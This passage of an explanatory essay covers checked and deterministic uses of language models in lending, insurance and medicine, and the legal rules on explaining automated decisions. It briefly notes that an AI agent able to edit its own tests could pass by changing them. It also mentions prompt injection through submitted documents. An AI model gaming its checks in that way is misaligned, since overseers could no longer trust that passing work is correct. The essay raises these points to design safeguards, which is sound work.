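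Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint First, Model Second*, tested a workflow of this kind on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of planning trips that satisfy many rules. The workflow met every rule in 35.56% of tasks, compared with 18.00% for ATLAS, a group of cooperating agents that used the same language model. It never visited the same restaurant twice, because its code ruled that out, while ReAct, a standard agent that chooses its own steps, made that mistake 156 times in 1,000 tasks. However, the workflow broke travellers' explicit requirements, such as budgets, more often than ATLAS did (336 times against 265). Qiu and colleagues say that more checks in the code would fix this, so the benefit seems limited to rules that somebody has programmed.

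Qiu and colleagues tested whether the workflow had won only because its designers knew the rules. They added the same rules to the other systems' prompts and ran those systems on 100 tasks. ATLAS scored 24.5 out of 100 and the workflow 37.2, which suggests that putting a rule in a model's prompt helps less than making the rule impossible to break.

The exact figures are doubtful. Qiu and colleagues report that the workflow broke commonsense rules only 11 times in 1,000 tasks. At least 98.9% of its plans should then have satisfied all of those rules, but they give the share as 54.44%. The score of 37.2 is an average of two pass rates, but those rates average about 71 in the main results. The workflow's lead over ATLAS fell to five percentage points when both used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

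Qiu and colleagues give a clearer example from a workflow in everyday use, which diagnoses servers that have run out of memory. Copying a server's memory pauses the server, which slows the service if people are using that server. Before the engineers added a check, these slowdowns happened about six times a quarter. The workflow now copies the memory only after the server is out of use, and the slowdowns have stopped. This was not a controlled experiment, but the check addresses the cause directly.

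Qi, Zhang and colleagues report that their agent, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded at 86.8% of computer tasks in three parts of the OSWorld benchmark, using at most 15 steps per task. The same model scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard with a limit of 100 steps. They did not run both systems themselves under the same conditions, so differences in prompts or tools could account for some of the gap.

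### Programs that a model writes once

A compiled system uses the model mostly before any applications arrive. In *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a model turns a written specification into short pieces of code. Other programs then check the code for security holes and syntax errors, run it on sample inputs, and compare its outputs with known correct answers. The lender could specify its rules about missed payments and repayments, have staff read the resulting code, and use that code for every application. Unlike a rule list learned from data, the code would express a policy the lender already had, and the lender could trace each refusal to a particular line.

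Trooskens and colleagues tested this on 400 tasks that required choosing a software function and filling in its inputs. The compiled code was right on 384 of them. The other 16 failed a comparison with answers the researchers already had, so they would never have gone into use. Repeated runs of the compiled code always agreed, while calling the model each time gave 95% repeatability at temperature zero. Writing the code took 9,600 tokens and each direct call to the model took 552, so the compiled version used fewer tokens overall after about 17 uses. To catch such failures, the lender would need old applications whose correct outcomes it was sure of, including some that tested each rule.

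Peer and Stabinger (2025), in *ATA*, use a model to translate insurance policies of 20 to 50 pages into formal logic. In that form, the lender's rules for refusing an applicant x would be

missed payments(x) ≥ 3 or repayments(x) > 0.35 × income(x) → decline(x)

When an application arrives, a language model extracts the facts. A theorem prover, which is a program that works out what follows from a set of statements, then decides the case:

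1. It combines the facts with the rules.
2. It adds the assumption that the lender should not decline the applicant.
3. If this leads to a contradiction, the refusal follows from the rules and the facts. If it does not, the refusal does not follow.

Suppose an applicant earns £2,000 a month, has missed one payment and would have to repay £900 a month. The limit is 35% of £2,000, or £700, so the assumption contradicts the repayment rule. The prover can list the statements that caused the contradiction, which are the repayment rule, the applicant's income and the proposed repayment. The missed payment is not listed because it played no part. The applicant therefore gets a faithful explanation of how the rules led to the refusal.

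On 130 travel insurance claims, the automatically written rules gave the right decision 72.94% of the time, compared with 65.88% when the same language model reasoned through the policy by itself. Peer and Stabinger then compared the rules with the policy, added missing clauses and conditions, and clarified ambiguous definitions. This raised accuracy to 87.17%, compared with 76.50% for a larger model by itself. They say they did not use the test claims to make these corrections, but the data are private, so outsiders cannot check. On dental claims, where they report only the uncorrected rules, the reasoning model did better (91.5% against 88.64%).

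ATA's accuracy did not vary between runs. The logic may not be the only reason, because the small model's accuracy was also constant on two of the three types of claim when it worked without logic or extended reasoning. When Peer and Stabinger reworded the travel claims, ATA's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, compared with 1.47 for the reasoning model. But even with the corrected rules, ATA got about one travel claim in eight wrong.

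### Exact rules and wrong facts

Suppose the lender's rules need five facts from each application, and the model reads each fact correctly 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is

0.99⁵ ≈ 95.1%

About 4,900 of every 100,000 applications would reach the rules with at least one wrong fact. For all five facts to be right in 99% of applications, the model would need to be about 99.8% accurate on each.

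The result is better if errors tend to occur together, for instance because a whole document is blurred. If every error fell on the same applications, 99% of applications would have all five facts right. The share cannot fall below 95% however the errors are spread, so independent errors are close to the worst case.

Some errors do not affect the decision. If the model reads a salary of £2,000 as £2,010, an applicant who would repay £300 a month stays well within the limit. But suppose the applicant who would repay £900 also receives a yearly bonus of £3,600, and the model adds the full amount to her monthly pay. Her repayments now seem to be 16% of her income instead of 45%, and the software approves the loan.

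Trooskens and colleagues found this weakness when they tested their method on 5,680 invoices, many of them poor scans. Code that relied only on fixed text patterns read 20.3% of key fields correctly. Adding a language model to the compiled code raised this to 80.0%, the same as the model achieved without the compiled code. The combination was better than the model alone at reading the individual items on each invoice, at 80.4% against 74.5%. If errors were independent, a system with 80% accuracy would get all five of five fields right on about a third of invoices.

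Code can catch some misreadings by checking whether a value is possible. In an example from Trooskens and colleagues, a model extracts facts from a patient's notes, and code decides whether an insurer will pay for a drug. The code sends the case to a person if the patient's long-term blood sugar is outside the range from 3 to 20. This would catch a reading of 65 where the notes say 6.5, but not a reading of 7.5. The check would also not help if the model reported diabetes in a patient whose notes only mentioned a diabetic mother.

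A missing fact can also be harmful. ATA pays a claim only if the prover can show that the policy covers it. If the model overlooks a fact that the claimant needs, the system refuses the claim, and the prover correctly reports that coverage does not follow from the facts it received.

Peer and Stabinger describe ATA as inherently immune to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document, because nobody can add new rules through a claim. They concede that an attacker might still change the facts, and a false salary is all a fraudster needs to get a loan.

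### Translating a policy into logic

The rules themselves can be wrong too. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service that checks language models' answers against a customer's written policy. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, it works in four stages:

1. The customer uploads a document, and a language model turns it into logical rules and variables.
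2. The customer reviews a report that links each rule to its source, then tests and corrects the rules.
3. When a chatbot gives an answer, a language model translates the conversation into the same variables.
4. A logic program checks the translated answer against the rules and reports what it finds. It does not block the answer, so the customer's software has to decide what to do.

A mistake in either translation can make the result wrong. Suppose the lender's policy limits repayments to 35% of income, meaning income after tax, but the translation uses income before tax. An applicant earns £3,000 a month before tax and £2,400 after tax. Her repayments would be £900 a month, which is 30% of her income before tax but 37.5% of her income after tax. If the lender's chatbot tells her that she qualifies, the service will confirm this wrong answer, because its reasoning is valid but starts from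 the wrong rule.

Testing may not reveal the mistake. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) points out that a correct and an incorrect translation can produce the same verdict. If the applicant would repay £1,200 a month, both versions of the rule refuse her, so a test with her application would pass. The paper proposes training a language model to score a translation by comparing it with the original text. This doesn't need a known correct translation, but the score is a statistical judgement rather than a proof.

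The rules may also leave out something important. AWS warns that a result of "VALID" covers only what the policy's variables capture. In its example, a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim permission to submit homework late, and the check may accept the claim if no variable records whether notes are genuine. The lender would have the same problem with forged payslips.

AWS has described the service's accuracy in different ways. Its launch article is titled *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) gives 99% as the maximum accuracy "at detecting correct responses". If this means the share of correct responses that the service accepts, a program that accepted everything would score 100%. *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* limits the figure to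 unambiguous translations into logic, which excludes many of the cases where mistakes are most likely. These are all AWS's own claims, and a buyer would need to measure how often the service accepts wrong answers about the buyer's own policy.

Variation between runs can help find ambiguous wording. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes VERIMED, a system that translates medical device requirements several times and checks whether the translations disagree. If the lender's policy mentions missed payments "in the past year", some translations might count back 12 months from the application and others might count from January. The lender could then decide which it meant. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the translations may all share a wrong assumption.

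People who review formal rules need help as well. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied rules about who may use which cloud services. On the hardest part of their user study, people reviewed changes to these rules with 39% accuracy. With a tool that described in readable form what the rules allowed, accuracy rose to 93%. A lender that relies on human review should therefore test whether its reviewers can detect mistakes, for example by planting a few.

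### Proposals that a checker accepts or rejects

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose letting a model's results vary as long as a fixed check decides which of them take effect. Let π(y) be the properties of a result y that matter to the organisation, and C the conditions that people set before the model starts. Two results y and y′ are equivalent if

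π(y) = π(y′)

and the checker accepts y only if π(y) satisfies C.

In their example, an AI agent has to add a check for invalid bank account numbers to payment software. The conditions include rejecting invalid numbers with the right error code, passing all earlier tests and using only approved software libraries. In one run, the agent's code meets every condition, so the checker accepts it. In another, the code may work but uses an unapproved library, so the checker rejects it. A third run produces different code that also meets every condition, and the checker accepts it. The agent must not be able to edit the tests, or it could pass by changing them. Accepted versions might still differ in whether they allow account numbers in lower case, if no condition covers this.

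The lender's model could propose a salary and identify the line of the payslip where it found the figure. A checker could confirm that the figure is on that line, that gross pay minus deductions equals take-home pay, and that the same take-home amount reached the applicant's bank account. Suppose similar checks on each of the five facts catch 80% of wrong readings and mistakenly reject 2% of correct ones. About 0.2% of the readings that pass are then wrong. If the results for the five facts are independent, all five are right in about 99.0% of the applications that pass every check, compared with 95.1% of applications without the checks. However, about 13% of applications fail at least one check and go to an officer.

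Mandl and colleagues suggest choosing the type of check by how easily people can verify a result and undo its effects:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | Accept automatically if the result passes | Accept, then review a sample or check later |
| **Hard to undo** | Check strictly before anything happens | Require human approval, or do not use a language model |

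Reading a salary belongs in the left-hand column, and predicting whether someone will default in the right-hand one. Mandl and colleagues present no measurements of their own, but they cite experiments by Dhage in which forcing an agent to use particular tools and checking its output had mixed effects on repeatability. Most set-ups became fully repeatable only when a program also checked the format of the agent's plan before the agent used any tools.

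### Proofs from an untrusted author

Suppose an unreliable stranger says that 8,051 equals 83 × 97. Finding those factors takes some work, but anyone can check them with one multiplication, so the stranger's honesty does not matter. The certificates in ARIA's programme rely on the same idea, and proof checkers such as Lean extend it to mathematics and software. The author writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program called a kernel accepts it only if each step follows by a fixed rule from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps.

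The reader still has to trust the kernel and the axioms. People can inspect a small kernel, or write another one independently and see whether it accepts the same proof. The reader also has to check that the theorem states the intended property. Suppose the lender asks for a program that sorts applications by date, and specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, and a model could give a valid proof that it does. The specification must also require that the output contain the same applications as the input. This requirement is easy to forget, although it is far easier to specify than the absence of harm to applicants.

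Running only verified code also excludes some correct programs. Trooskens and colleagues cite Astrogator, a tool for verifying code written by language models, which confirmed correct code in 83% of cases. A user who ran only verified programs would therefore have rejected about one correct program in six.

In mathematics, formalised and unformalised results from the same AI system deserve different levels of confidence. If the kernel has accepted a formal proof, a mathematician needs to check only that the formal statement and its definitions match the claim. If the proof is in prose, she has to check every step, and fluent writing can make a gap hard to notice. Until experts have done this, it is safer to treat the result as a conjecture with an argument in its favour. The system's formalised successes are only weak evidence for its other results, some of which may have gone unformalised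 because they contain mistakes.

### Coverage, flexibility and upkeep

Fixed forms and rules work badly for unusual cases. A beekeeper who earns most of her money in late summer has no typical monthly income. If the program requires a monthly figure, the model has to invent one. Mandl and colleagues therefore recommend letting a model stop and request help when a requirement is ambiguous or the evidence is insufficient. The beekeeper's application would then go to an officer, who needs the time and authority to depart from the standard rules.

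For some tasks, no one can write down the steps in advance. Qiu and colleagues tested their workflow on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. The workflow completed 56.7% of 30 tasks, compared with 43.3% for ReAct, but both failed on several kinds of task that required discovering what to do, such as growing plants. Qi, Zhang and colleagues accept that open-ended research may suit an agent that chooses its own steps. The lender could use such an agent to investigate a suspected fraud, but use a fixed workflow to control any payments.

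Writing the code may be easier than settling the rules it has to follow. Qiu and colleagues tracked 53 workflows that people wrote with AI assistance, and more than 90% passed a basic test within five rounds of dialogue. Some of the others failed because the organisation's rules contradicted each other, and someone had to resolve the conflict before the rules could be coded. The lender might find that one department counts a payment as missed after a day and another after a month. Resolving this delays the software, but the lender also learns that its officers had been treating people inconsistently.

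Rules also need updating when laws, products or documents change. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced tools to help customers improve their rules with less manual work. AWS says the software suggests corrections when tests fail, and the customer approves each one. A customer who approves every change that makes the tests pass may end up with rules that fit the tests better than they fit the policy.

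Replacing the language model can change the results even if the rules stay the same. When Peer and Stabinger tried four models with their corrected travel insurance rules, accuracy ranged from 80.25% to 87.17%. A lender that switched models would have to measure the new model's reading errors, including how often they changed a decision.

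## What courts, regulators and certifiers accept as evidence

Most of the relevant rules create a duty either to give reasons to a person, such as a refused loan applicant, or to show an authority, such as a banking supervisor, evidence that a model works. The imaginary lender works in pounds, but the rules below would apply to its business in the European Union, the United States or Canada.

### A refused phone contract in Vienna

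The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Article 15 then entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The main ruling on what this phrase requires is the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

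A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in the judgment as CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. She went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet replied that trade secrecy protected it from disclosing more than it already had. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that indicated very good credit. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this information did not let her understand how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at the score. Dun & Bradstreet disclosed nothing more, the City of Vienna declined to enforce the 2019 ruling, and CK went back to court.

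The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the data about her, the formula, the value the formula gave to each fact, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the EU court how much of this the GDPR required.

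The EU Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she could easily understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse a company from explaining it. However, the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different facts about CK would have changed the result. If the score she received did conflict with the assessment behind the refusal, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference too.

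The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is merely plausible, so the ruling in effect requires faithfulness. The lender could probably comply by rerunning its network with one figure changed and telling the applicant, for example, that £1,000 less debt would have led to approval. But she can't rerun the network herself, so she has to trust the lender's account. The Vienna court had asked whether an explanation must let her check that the decision really rested on it. The EU court did not include that requirement in its answer, and said only that she has a separate right to check that the data about her are correct.

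### Trade secrets

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law normally denied people access if it would expose a trade secret. The EU Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion, because an authority or court has to consider each case.

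The lender therefore can't decide for itself that its network is too valuable to explain. The procedure also gives applicants some protection against false explanations, since an authority with access to the network could rerun an application and compare the result with what the lender said. The authority would need staff who know how to do this.

### When an officer makes the decision

The right in CK's case applies only to solely automated decisions. The lender's officers can override a score, but the right may still apply if they rarely do so. In the SCHUFA case in December 2023, the same court treated a credit agency's score as itself an automated decision, provided that the business receiving the score relied on it heavily. The right would probably also apply if an officer confirmed every refusal without reading the application.

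Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions in which people play a larger part. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a system the Act classes as high-risk, such as one used for credit scoring, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An officer who refuses an applicant with a score of 0.31 would have to tell him what part the score played and what else she considered. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR remains the main source for fully automated refusals.

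The start date of this right is unclear. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main duties for credit scoring and other listed uses to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which are in the postponed chapter. A lender could reasonably argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027, and a court may have to decide.

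### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law has required lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The lender must give the specific principal reasons or tell her she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her.

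The commentary also describes how to pick the reasons when a lender uses a points system. One accepted method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for her payment history, 25 for her debts and 30 for her income, and people who just passed average 40, 35 and 32. She is 30, 10 and 2 points short, so the lender would list her payment history first and her debts second.

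A neural network doesn't assign points to each factor, so the lender would need a method like SHAP to choose which reasons to give. But two models can give an applicant the same SHAP scores, and so the same notice, even if reducing her debt would help her much more under one than under the other. Both notices could still be accurate, because Regulation B requires the lender to say what counted against her. The statement suggested in CK's case would instead tell her what would have changed the result.

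In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. It also warned that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate them. Circulars only interpret the law, and the Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so it is safer for a lender to rely on the regulation itself.

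Banking supervisors have also been replacing their guidance. In 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, along with several other documents on models. On 4 November, in *Super Intelligence* (2026), it announced a framework for its examiners. Federal agencies now use "super intelligence" to mean all AI, however capable. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the framework scores each use of AI partly by whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for a refusal notice. The framework's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second.

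### Accuracy and transparency under the AI Act

Articles 13 and 15 of the AI Act apply to the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The lender would be the provider of a network it built for itself. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no figure for any of them. The provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured.

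Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must describe the system's limitations, when it may cause harm and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe any technical features that help explain its outputs, but only "where applicable". A provider could therefore try to sell an opaque network with thorough test results and clear warnings. A lender that bought it would still owe applicants an explanation under Article 86, so it should check before signing whether the provider can help it give one.

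The provider of a credit-scoring system can assess its own compliance with these requirements, without an outside certifier, although authorities can inspect its documents later. The requirements apply from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and other listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

### Medical software that changes after approval

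Test results apply only to the version that somebody tested, which is a problem if the manufacturer wants to keep retraining its software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with this through predetermined change control plans, which Congress authorised in 2022. The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan contain:

1. A description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
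2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests that a new version must pass and the way users will receive it.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol limits the risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without another application. Suppose a program detects strokes on images from two makes of scanner, and its plan allows retraining for a third. The protocol might require each new version to detect at least 92% of strokes on images from the third make and to do no worse than the old version on the other two. Hospitals would receive any version that passed. The FDA would have approved the test in advance, without examining that version or learning how it detects a stroke.

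Such a test has to be hard to pass by luck. If each version that is too inaccurate has a 5% chance of passing, and a manufacturer tests 20 of them with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The FDA recommends keeping test data separate from training data, but a manufacturer can still pass by luck if it can keep trying until a version passes.

### Learning assurance in aviation

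The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes asking for evidence about both performance and explanation. Its 2024 concept paper covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, and in November 2025 the agency proposed more detailed guidance for consultation. Articles 13 and 15 of the AI Act do not apply directly to aircraft, but the EU must take them into account when it writes aviation rules.

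Ordinary aviation software gets approval partly because engineers can trace its code back to written requirements. Nobody can do this for the numbers in a neural network, so EASA proposes a process called learning assurance. For a camera system that finds runways, the developer would, in outline:

1. Define the conditions in which the system will work, such as distance, light and weather.
2. Show that the training and test data are accurate and cover those conditions.
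3. Document the training and show that it is reproducible.
4. Measure how well the trained model works on new data and how stable its output is when the input changes slightly.
5. Show that the version installed on the aircraft still meets the requirements.

The last step is needed because the aircraft's computer may do the arithmetic differently from the machine that trained the model. Formal proofs of local robustness could contribute to the fourth step. EASA has studied formal methods for this purpose with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace.

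EASA distinguishes explanations by who will use them. Engineers and accident investigators need enough detail to find faults, including recordings of what the system did. Pilots need a short explanation in time to act on it. The runway system might draw a box around the runway it has found and show a warning when fog is thicker than the system was designed for. The experiments on reliance suggest that EASA should also ask whether pilots catch more of the system's mistakes with such a display than without it.

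### Canadian guidance on bank models

*Guideline E-23* from OSFI, Canada's federal supervisor of banks and insurers, sets out how Canadian institutions should manage model risk. Model risk is the risk of losses or other harm from the way an institution designs or uses a model. OSFI published the final version on 11 September 2025, according to Blakes' *OSFI Releases Final Guideline E-23 for Model Risk Management and AI Use*, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027.

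How much explanation OSFI expects depends on the model's purpose, how autonomous it is, what the law requires and how it could affect customers. Under OSFI's guidance, reviewers should confirm that a model's outputs are explainable enough for its intended use. For a "black box" model, the institution should consider whether it needs other controls, so an opaque model is acceptable in principle. During the consultation, institutions asked for more guidance on explainability, and OSFI replied that it had added some at each stage of a model's life.

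The guideline is more specific about testing. People who did not develop the model should review it when it is new, after changes and at intervals that depend on its risk. The institution should keep monitoring the model's performance, its input data and any outside components, including new versions. It can approve a model with known weaknesses if it adds safeguards or justifies its decision. As a safeguard, the lender might have an officer review every refusal with a score between 0.2 and 0.25.

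### American guidance on bank models

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued new guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's announcement, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), says the guidance replaces a 2011 letter and is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The guidance itself, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, says supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, though they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices.

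The Federal Reserve treats explanation as one source of evidence among several. For some models, banks can evaluate the theory behind the design. For others, it suggests that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. Benchmarking doesn't require explaining how either model works. Banks should also compare predictions with actual outcomes and keep monitoring the model. A lender could do all of this with a network that nobody understands, if it could still give the reasons Regulation B requires.

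The April guidance excludes generative AI and agents, so it covers the lender's scoring network but not its language model. The framework that the OCC published in November covers generative AI and agents at the banks it supervises. The OCC (2026) ties the strength of a bank's controls to the consequences of a failure, and notes that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents.

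The framework creates no new requirements and, as Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes, mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. One suggestion is to define what a system is allowed to do in testable terms, and to treat any action outside those limits as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. American regulators were already asking in October whether banks could track and audit the decisions of AI agents, according to a Reuters report carried in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

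### Whether any rule requires identical outputs

None of these rules requires bitwise determinism, or even that the same input always give the same output. Some of them use words such as "consistently" and "repeatable", but about other things:

| Source | Wording | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Systems must "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle" | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
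| OSFI | "clear, consistent, and repeatable practices for developing models" | How staff develop models |
| Federal Reserve | "deterministic rule-based processes" | Software that the guidance excludes |

A system that misreads a random 3% of payslips on each run could satisfy Article 15, if that error rate were appropriate and stayed the same. EASA's request for reproducible training is about how the developer makes the model, and the GDPR ruling is about explaining a decision somebody has already received.

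The FDA came closer to describing determinism in a 2019 discussion paper. It said the AI devices it had approved were typically "locked", meaning that the algorithm "provides the same result each time the same input is applied to it" and does not change with use. The paper did not require later devices to be locked, and change control plans now let manufacturers alter the algorithm after approval.

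Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC believes validating a system only once may not be enough if its outputs are nondeterministic or its behaviour changes with updates and prompts.

Repeatability can still make other duties easier to meet. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* says banks should consider keeping records good enough to reconstruct significant AI actions. A replay can add to such records, and keeping a retired model for a set period, as E-23 advises, would help the lender replay old decisions.

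The explanation in CK's case would be harder to give if the decisions were not repeatable. If the lender let a language model decide applications by sampling its answers, the lender could not truthfully tell an applicant that £1,000 less debt would have led to approval, because the model might approve her on one run and refuse her on the next with the same figures. At best, the lender could tell her that her chance of approval would have risen, for example from 30% to 80%, and she might reasonably ask why she was not given another run.

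### The lender's three systems

The rules treat the lender's scoring network, the language model that reads its payslips, and the three hand-written rules that could replace the network quite differently:

| | Scoring network | Language model | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GDPR, for automated refusals** | Reasons owed | Reasons owed if its figures affect the decision | Reasons owed |
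| **AI Act, from December 2027** | High-risk | Possibly exempt | Probably not AI under the Act |
| **US guidance of April 2026** | Covered | Excluded | Probably excluded |
| **Canada's E-23** | Covered | Covered | Probably covered, with lighter duties if the risk is low |

The AI Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A rule list that a program such as CORELS learned from data would not be excluded, even if it were as short, readable and repeatable as one written by people. The American guidance similarly excludes rule-based software only if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies it. Neither exclusion affects the applicant's right to reasons, because the GDPR applies to automated decisions whether or not they involve AI, and Regulation B applies to refusals however the lender reaches them.

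The language model may escape the AI Act's high-risk duties even though it can cause a wrong refusal. The Act exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, and its preamble gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, and a regulator might treat the language model and the network as a single system. If the model mistook an applicant's fortnightly pay for monthly pay, it would roughly halve her recorded income, and the network might refuse her. Under the GDPR, she could demand the data the lender used, find the wrong figure and have the lender correct it. An American refusal notice might say only that her income was insufficient, which would suggest that something was wrong but not show her the figure.
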